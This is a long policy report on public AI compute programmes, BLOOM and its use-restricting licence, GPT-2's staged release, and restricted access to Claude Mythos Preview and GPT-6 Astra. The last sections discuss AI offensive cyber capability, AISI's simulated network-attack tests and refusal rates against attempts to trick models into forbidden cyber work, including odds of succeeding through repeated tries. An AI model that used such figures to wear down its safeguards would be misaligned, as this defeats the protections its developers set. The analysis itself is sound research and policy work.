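The most powerful AI Factory machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the working speed per chip assumed earlier, it could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 24 days if it did nothing else. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the 2026 regulation describes the AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

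The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the gigafactories in February 2025 to close this gap. A full-size gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for seven projects, four medium and three large, in two phases. The minimum sizes and the EU's contributions are as follows:

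| | Each medium project | Each large project | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Full size, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Power for computing at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

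Only the first phase has firm funding. The other €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which begins in 2028. A medium gigafactory at its first-phase minimum would be barely larger than JUPITER, so the funded phase doesn't yet deliver the promised increase in size.

### Private owners and public customers

The gigafactories also reverse EuroHPC's usual form of ownership. The regulation allowed EuroHPC either to own part of the computing equipment for at least five years or to promise to buy computing time, and the tender uses the second option. A private or public-private consortium will raise the money, build the site and run it, and public authorities will pay for their share of its computing time over five years. Payments begin only after the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, so the consortium bears most of the early risk.

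EuroHPC's reason is the cost, which it estimates at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. It describes the public side as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose guaranteed orders help a project raise private money. The plan is for €10 billion from the EU and national governments to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the first €100 million, a medium project must spend at least €588 million on equipment (100 ÷ 0.17). If the host country only matches the EU, public purchases will equal at most 34% of the equipment cost. The public share of the total cost, including buildings, staff and electricity, would be smaller still. Most of the computing time will probably go to commercial customers.

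Eighteen EU countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The bidders are mainly companies, often with governments as partners. The Spanish consortium consists of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. In the Nordic and Baltic countries, the telecoms company Telia has teamed up with Nokia and three smaller firms, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

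Public authorities keep some control over these partners. EU entities or nationals must control the company that leads each bid. A governance body made up of the Commission and the funding countries must approve major changes of ownership or purpose, and any access for foreign users that might threaten EU security or autonomy. These formal powers are stronger than those NSF has over NAIRR's donors, but they apply only if companies decide to build.

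That decision is still uncertain. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not settled their budgets. The deadline for large projects moved to 3 December, and then to 30 December to give bidders longer to prepare. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid in November but had doubts about the economics.

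Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's anonymous interviews, reports that bidders doubted many European companies would rent computing power to train their own models. Bidders also objected to splitting capacity evenly between training models and using them, because they estimated demand at about 30% training and 70% use. This second complaint seems overstated, since the even split in the tender covers only the time that public authorities initially buy from medium projects, and is between development platforms and ready-made AI services. The doubt about demand is more serious, because commercial customers must pay for most of each site.

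If the consortia do not take part, Europe will have a law, a budget and a purchasing agreement but no gigafactories. The states started the project and wrote its terms, but it depends on private builders far more than EuroHPC's existing supercomputers do.

### How researchers get access and what they owe

NAIRR applicants apply through the programme's central portal, which offers resources from many providers. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from a commercial grants service, describes a monthly allocation cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions. NSF oversees the process with other federal agencies. According to programme notices that Granted reproduces, teachers who receive computing time for a class file progress and final reports, partly to keep the resource providers engaged. Students' results so help show donors that their contributions are worthwhile.

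In Europe, researchers, companies and public bodies apply to EuroHPC's access calls for time on its supercomputers. EuroHPC's governing board will set the conditions for the EU's share of gigafactory time, within the limits of the 2026 regulation. Access must be free for public bodies, for industrial research under the main EU programmes, and for small and growing firms developing their own innovations. If one type of user gets far more or less time than its demand justifies, the board must correct the imbalance.

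The regulation also lets EuroHPC use computing time to influence how developers release models. EuroHPC may give free time at AI Factories or gigafactories to European projects that build open frontier models, and it will choose the projects through an EU-wide competition. In return, the models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The provision sets no timetable or safety test for their release. Researchers had already used public compute to train an open model, BLOOM, on the French supercomputer Jean Zay.

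Neither programme is yet a commons in Garrido-Merchán's sense, although NAIRR will give users somewhat more say through a forum with an elected chair and board. The forum can tell the operations centre what researchers need, but NSF and its federal partners will still decide what NAIRR is for.

### The scale of public compute

At full size, the seven gigafactories would need at least 930 MW for computing, with four projects at 120 MW and three at 150 MW. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, was then the largest AI data centre in operation. Europe's whole plan would therefore need roughly as much power as one existing private data centre, although the two figures may not count exactly the same equipment.

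The first phase, which has firm funding, is much smaller. EuroHPC expects it to need 15–30 MW at each medium project and 20–50 MW at each large one, or 120–270 MW in total. That is 13–29% of Colossus 2's power. The sites would open around 2028, since a consortium has up to 18 months to build after signing its contract. The largest private sites will probably have grown by then.

A similar sum for NAIRR would mean little, because its resources include datasets and access to companies' models as well as chips. Not every researcher needs a frontier-scale cluster, since a team can test a finished model or train a small one with a tiny fraction of this power. The gap matters most to researchers who want to train frontier models themselves, and neither programme offers them anything close to the computing power of a leading company.

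### Whether public money strengthens the largest suppliers

Critics worry that programmes meant to reduce dependence on a few technology companies will increase it. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, warn that public AI computers can entrench monopolies unless governments also act to open up the market. They see vouchers for commercial cloud services as a more direct danger, because these may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate. Nvidia's chips also deepen dependence because they need the company's own CUDA software. A laboratory that has spent years writing code for donated Nvidia machines has a good reason to choose Nvidia again when it has money to spend.

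Criticism of the EU's AI gigafactories concerns their customers as well as their chips. Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the tender lets the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) act as anchor customers. Hyperscalers may run their part of a site autonomously and largely outside its sovereignty conditions, although user screening still applies to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new space in Europe's shared data centres. Open Future expects that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

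The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers held a dominant or controlling position. The rule that EU entities or nationals must control the lead company meets part of that request, but a foreign company could still become so large a customer that the site depends on it.

The best reply to the critics is that researchers need computing power now. NSF says that NAIRR has enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". NSF runs the programme and offers no comparison group, but the claim is plausible for universities without large clusters. A similar argument applies to the gigafactories, because hyperscalers' orders could pay for sites that European researchers would also use.

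This reply justifies providing access but doesn't address the concern about dependence, because a programme can help researchers and strengthen its suppliers at the same time. The two programmes probably differ in how much they strengthen their suppliers. NAIRR's operating grant buys no research hardware, and Nvidia already has more customers than chips, so the programme can add little to the company's market power. The risk is greater for NAIRR's users than for the market. For example, a team that studied OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits could lose those credits if the company disliked the results.

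The gigafactories involve far more money, and much of it will go to American chipmakers. According to CDE Almería, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia. Stan (2026) also notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips remain American. The US government could therefore affect the project through export controls, even though EU entities would run the sites.

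Davies and Vipra recommend that governments insulate such programmes from industry lobbying, explore conditions on users' access and consider separate measures against market concentration. The EU has adopted some safeguards. It requires extra protection against conflicts of interest when a chip or equipment supplier joins a consortium. EuroHPC may also negotiate bulk contracts for processors, which could give European buyers more bargaining power. Under the tender, each site should run on European-controlled software within four years of opening. The tender sets no such deadline for chips, where Europe's dependence is greatest, and only encourages bidders to consider European designs in the second phase.

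## BLOOM, a model built by researchers on a public supercomputer

In 2021 the French state gave one group of researchers, the BigScience workshop, enough time on the Jean Zay supercomputer to train a single large language model. Public computing programmes usually divide their machines among many separate projects. The workshop released the model in July 2022 under the name BLOOM, with a licence its members had written. Researchers coordinated both compute and release in this case, though they relied heavily on the public grant and on one company.

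### How BigScience began and worked

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and two people from French public computing. Stéphane Requena worked for GENCI, which owns Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée for IDRIS, the national centre that runs it. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 AI chips could offer the field, and soon settled on a model of about 100 billion parameters. Companies trained most such models in private, without oversight from other researchers. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the volunteer collective EleutherAI was then the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China.

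BigScience grew from ten working groups to thirty, covering subjects such as data, model design, engineering, evaluation, ethics and law. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, so most registrants probably did little or only followed along. The contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States.

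Members decided by consensus. Before moving on, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. Any three fluent speakers of a language could add it to the training data if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the project processed them. The final data covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

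BigScience never became a legal entity. Setting one up would have taken too long, and an informal project let people from industry join without much scrutiny from their employers. But without legal status, BigScience could not pay contributors or raise money for anything besides compute. Hugging Face made up for much of this by hosting the discussions, supplying one full-time and one part-time programme manager, and using its own resources when consensus was too slow for a deadline. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

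The state influenced the project mostly through the schedule, because the availability of the Jean Zay supercomputer set the deadline for the training data. Ideally, the members would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned and analysed the texts. Instead, they had to do much of this at once, and they could not finish building a planned international body for data governance before training began.

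The project could not have produced a model of this size without the grant from the French public bodies, whereas it might only have missed its deadlines if Hugging Face had left. BigScience therefore doesn't quite meet the definition of non-state-led coordination, because it needed a government to act. It was closer to orchestration, since public bodies gave computing time to an outside group whose aims they shared and let its members write the rules.

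### The compute, then and now

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for about three and a half months. Le Scao and colleagues give its size as 176 billion parameters and its training data as 366 billion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

That works out to roughly 110 trillion operations a second for each of the 384 chips over about 106 days, or about a third of the A100's theoretical peak of 312 trillion. This average is plausible, since the engineers reached 156 trillion in their fastest configuration. The team estimated that the final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, while test runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. If emissions are a fair guide to compute, researchers who want to train a model like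 BLOOM should ask for nearly three times the compute that the final run will use.

BLOOM performed respectably for 2022. It had about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. On English tests of language understanding, it generally trailed OPT, a model of similar size from Meta, when the prompt contained no worked example, but matched or beat it when the prompt included one. BLOOM also summarised texts in several languages better than OPT. It translated very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba, two languages scarce in its training data. BigScience ran these comparisons itself, but it published its prompts and the mixed results as well as the good ones.

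The frontier then moved away very quickly. GPT-4, released eight months after BLOOM, took about 50 times as much compute. One of the largest published estimates for any model is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.9 × 10²³) ≈ 1,300

BigScience's 384 chips would need almost 380 years for a run of that size. Newer public machines narrow the gap but don't close it. At the working speed per chip assumed earlier, JUPITER in Germany could do the run in about 20 months. If one of Europe's large gigafactories is built, it could do the run in about five months at full size.

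So researchers could in principle train a model at the scale of Grok 4 on public machines, but a government would have to give one project exclusive use of its best supercomputer for well over a year, and companies would have trained something larger by then. France gave up much less for BLOOM. Researcher-led training remains realistic well below the frontier, where a few hundred or a few thousand chips are enough and the BigScience method seems to work. At the frontier, better organisation among researchers would not make up for the shortage of chips.

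### A licence with forbidden uses

Researchers who lack the resources to draw up their own legal agreement for a model often have to choose between releasing it with no restrictions and not releasing it at all, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) is meant to offer a third choice, in which the developer gives the model away but forbids certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a "legally enforceable" complement to legislation.

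The licence that BigScience (2022) wrote for BLOOM begins by allowing anyone, anywhere, to copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge, including for commercial use. This permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Meta, by contrast, had released OPT for research only.

The restrictions are in paragraph 5 and an attachment, which lists thirteen forbidden uses. Several cover conduct that is often illegal anyway, such as harming minors, harassment and discrimination. Others go further than most laws did in 2022. A user may not:

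- publish text from the model without clearly disclosing that a machine generated it;
- use it to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- let it make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights;
- use it to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime.

The list doesn't mention weapons or malicious software, although some other licences at the time restricted military use. BigScience's members were evidently more worried about discrimination and deception than about the model's use in cyberattacks or weapons development.

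Under paragraph 4, anyone who shares BLOOM or offers it as an online service must include the same restrictions as an enforceable term in their own contracts. This duty also covers modified versions of BLOOM and new models trained on its output to perform similarly.

Suppose a company adapts BLOOM to draft letters for banks and rents it out. It can charge what it likes and keep its modified version private, but its contracts must bar the banks from all thirteen prohibited uses, and the banks must disclose that a machine wrote the letters. A clinic that later rents the service to interpret blood tests would break the terms, but BigScience would probably never find out.

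These terms apply only once somebody has the model. BigScience's licence does not require developers to pass a safety test before release, and it sets no timetable for releasing a model in stages.

### How widely developers adopted such licences

In August 2022 BigScience (2022) published a general version of the licence that developers could apply to any model. McDuff and colleagues then counted licences on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public collection of models. McDuff and his co-author Danish Contractor helped to devise these licences, so they have an interest in a high count, but some of their figures are unfavourable to the idea. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) provides the 2025 figures.

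| Date | Models with such a licence | Share of all licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The last number of models is the share multiplied by the total of almost 650,000 licensed models. The 2025 study seems to use a broader definition, which includes licences from companies such as Meta, so the fall in share is probably real. By then 61.5% of licensed models had an ordinary open-source licence.

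Much of the early growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which used a version of BigScience's licence. People who published modified versions of Stable Diffusion had to pass the restrictions on, so not all of the 41,700 models counted in January 2024 reflect an independent decision to use a responsible licence. Measured by downloads instead of number of models, these licences ranked only fourth.

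Developers also changed the terms to suit themselves. The Stable Diffusion version dropped two restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative, a group that develops such licences. One required users to disclose machine-made content and the other forbade impersonating people without their consent, both obvious concerns with an image generator. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such clauses. Meta and Google have kept lists of forbidden uses, with wording on harassment similar to BigScience's. The similarity suggests a shared norm but doesn't show that these companies took it from BigScience, and they write and enforce their own terms.

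### Whether the licence is open, and whether anyone can enforce it

Supporters of open-source software object to calling such a licence open because they hold that users must be free to run software for any purpose, and a list of thirteen forbidden purposes conflicts with that. McDuff and colleagues accept this objection and distinguish such licences from open-source ones. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, began work on a definition for AI partly because of these licences. In reply, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that "open" refers to free access and freedom to redistribute the model and its modified versions.

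This reply clears up the vocabulary but leaves some practical problems. A developer who builds on code under the GPL, a common open-source licence, may be unable to add use restrictions. Someone who combines several restricted models will probably have to follow the strictest set of terms. A researcher whose harmless medical project falls under a ban has to ask the licensor for an exception, which for BLOOM would mean asking a workshop whose organised work ended before the model came out.

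The objection about enforcement is more serious. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that people who pass on a model must make the restrictions enforceable but have no duty to enforce them, and that the license does not make clear who could. According to McDuff and colleagues, no court had tested such clauses by 2025. Software can often detect that a product contains licensed code, but it is much worse at detecting how customers use the product.

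The RAIL Initiative answers that enforcement is up to the licensor, and that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. It also cites paragraph 7, which lets the licensor restrict misuse remotely. That could help with a model the licensor hosts, but not with weights a user has already downloaded. The deterrence argument is plausible for a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but weak for an anonymous harasser. McDuff and colleagues concede part of the objection by calling for new ways to trace models and report violations.

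BLOOM's licence is also difficult to enforce because the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", hundreds of people who never formed an organisation. Some of them might be able to sue, but none has the duty or the budget to do so.

Garrido-Merchán cites BigScience as an example of a commons for AI models. That description fits how BLOOM was made, since contributors could shape the rules and gained a say over languages by doing the work. It fits the finished model less well, because nobody monitors its users and there are no graduated penalties for breaking the rules.

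### Apertus and what survived by 2026

BigScience held its last workshop in May 2022. Some of its work continued in BigCode, which built a model for writing computer code, and in a few smaller projects. In a closing survey of only 24 respondents, almost 70% were willing to join a follow-up.

Switzerland offers a better test of whether this form of cooperation survived. In 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative, a group of researchers centred on the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, published a language model called Apertus. As in France, the computing time came from a public grant. *Apertus* (2025) credits the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs a machine called Alps. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Alps has 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and that its launch triggered the decision to build the model. If each of these chips works about as fast as an H100, Alps could repeat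 BLOOM's training run in about a day but would need more than three and a half years to repeat Grok 4's.

Public institutions took more of the initiative in Switzerland than in France. In France, Jean Zay was already running when Wolf and the two French officials thought of using it for a language model. In Switzerland, ETH Zurich and EPFL announced before Alps opened that the machine should produce open-source models and so support the country's digital sovereignty, according to *Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* (2024).

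Companies still took part in Apertus, but none seems to have had the role Hugging Face had in BigScience. The team thanks Hugging Face's researchers and the telecoms company Swisscom, among many others. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (April 2026) called technical support from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE "instrumental" to the project's success. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, so this is only modest evidence of how much the project depended on these companies.

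The Swiss team has published its training recipes and designed the project so that institutions without the means to build a whole model could reuse parts of it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* also cites respect for data rights as a reason for training the Swiss model from scratch. That approach makes the developer responsible before release, whereas BLOOM's licence placed much of the responsibility on users afterwards.

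The combination of a public supercomputer, academic researchers, corporate help and an open release has therefore continued after BigScience ended. It is less clear that the open workshop, with volunteers from 38 countries and decisions by consensus, has done so. Universities and a national computing centre can pay staff and maintain a model for years, which BigScience could not. Members had asked for something similar in BigScience's closing survey, where most of the suggestions for next time were for more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier.

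## Two models their makers held back: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

BLOOM's licence governs people who already have the model. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have each tried to act earlier, by controlling who gets a model and when. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps during 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had picked. No law required either company to limit access, and both hoped to influence the rest of the field. Some of the same people were involved, including Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement and now runs Anthropic.

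### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages, and could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, along with the training data and code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

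OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It had not yet announced a sequence of releases, and introduced the term "staged release" in May, with the next version. Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the new version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Withheld the data and training code |
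| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing the two larger versions with chosen partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a standard contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full model, and noted that many groups could already train something similar. The release schedule therefore depended partly on what other laboratories could do.

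### What OpenAI learned from the delay

OpenAI worked with four research institutions during these months. One of them, Cornell University, tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. On Cornell's 10-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, which was already public, and OpenAI cited the small further increase as a reason to release the full model.

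Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that someone could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Their test could not show how likely such misuse was. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but admitted that it could not know of every threat. This is also weak evidence about the full model, which few people had been able to use.

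OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that misjudged 5% of both kinds would mostly flag human writing. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly to help others work on detection.

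### The critics

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. IEEE Spectrum quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was "how unremarkable the technology is".

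The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that secrecy suits only certain dangerous technologies. It said GPT-2 was not one of them, so withholding it hurt research without making anyone safer. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not study those risks without the model. It wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics.

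OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to a test in which a model must predict a missing word from a long passage. The test measures perplexity, which is loosely the number of words the model is still choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, a large improvement on the previous record, which OpenAI put at 99. People score roughly 1 to 2.

The charge that OpenAI hyped GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with the charge that withholding it harmed research, because if the model was unremarkable, researchers lost little by waiting for it. EFF's complaint is stronger, because a company that asks others to accept its judgement of a risk should let them check it. OpenAI partly addressed this complaint by sharing the model with universities, but it chose which ones.

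### How far staged release spread

Several laboratories followed OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face held back the large version of a conversational model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with GROVER, a GPT-2-style model they used to study detection. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and justified the size by pointing to the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER.

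By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size copy. The student who wrote *Addendum* had trained one and decided against releasing it after others argued with him, though his copy also performed significantly worse than the original. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they meant speaking frankly about proprietary systems and because it was often unclear whom to contact.

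The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, hosted a discussion with OpenAI and then ran a project on publication norms. Its research director called staged release a useful experiment, according to MIT Technology Review. From 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to discuss the social effects of their work but did not ask them to delay releasing models.

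The restraint ended within the year. After OpenAI's August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 they had trained at Brown University. They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate. Cohen thought withholding GPT-2 had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. By November other groups had released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its staged release schedule to give the field one complete test case.

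Staged release survived mainly as advice. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it, but nobody had settled on a standard interval between steps. In 2022 Stability AI tried a version of it with Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

By then, OpenAI had changed its own approach. GPT-2's staged release had ended with an open model. OpenAI was similarly cautious with GPT-3, which followed in 2020, but it sold access through an API and never published the weights.

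If a developer chooses who gets early access to its model, outside auditors might soften their findings for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should decide who gets a model early. In 2026, Anthropic itself chose who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

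Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

An attacker could use such a model to break into systems, and a defender could use it to find and repair the flaws first. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long and wanted defenders to start early. It also lacked safeguards that reliably blocked dangerous requests, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model. Anthropic had firmer evidence for its decision than OpenAI had in 2019, because it could describe real flaws that the software's maintainers had since repaired, while OpenAI had mostly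 warned of things people might do with GPT-2.

The defensive programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven outside partners at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model to examine their own and open-source code. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

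Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among some 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, the organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it only has to run the model. It also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

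On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

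By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's own count. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. The partners' head start protects people only to the extent that they fix flaws before it ends. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expected attackers with AI to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

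### The UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check on Anthropic's claims. Its best-known test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

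The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the rise could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

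Epoch AI notes that Glasswing's participants received a much stronger version of Mythos Preview than the early version some testers had used. AISI's first result therefore probably understated how capable the model Anthropic was holding back was.

In other ways the tests were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

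AISI's results also leave it unclear how much Anthropic needed to withhold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did at first. But OpenAI restricted only a variant with fewer guardrails, which it reserved for vetted defenders.

### From a withheld model to tiers of access

OpenAI was already working on restricted access when Anthropic announced Glasswing. Two days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. OpenAI can hardly have designed the product in two days, so it was probably responding to the same risks and customers as Anthropic rather than copying it.

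Anthropic then moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether this practice had spread. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. A model with this rating can, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for defenders,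 would get them later.

Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes a more specialised tier, Daybreak Red, for security research. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

Ordinary users got Astra with stronger refusals. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough, because users can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors use and can stop a task. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful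 cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the limits would block some legitimate security work.

By late 2026 both companies offered their strongest models widely with safeguards, and with fewer safeguards to customers they had vetted. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of cyber access to applicants and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2, the public version, has more safeguards. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

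Anthropic's decision to keep a whole model from the public did not become a norm. Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class within nine weeks. The two companies both came to restrict particular functions instead, and neither can penalise the other for dropping the practice.

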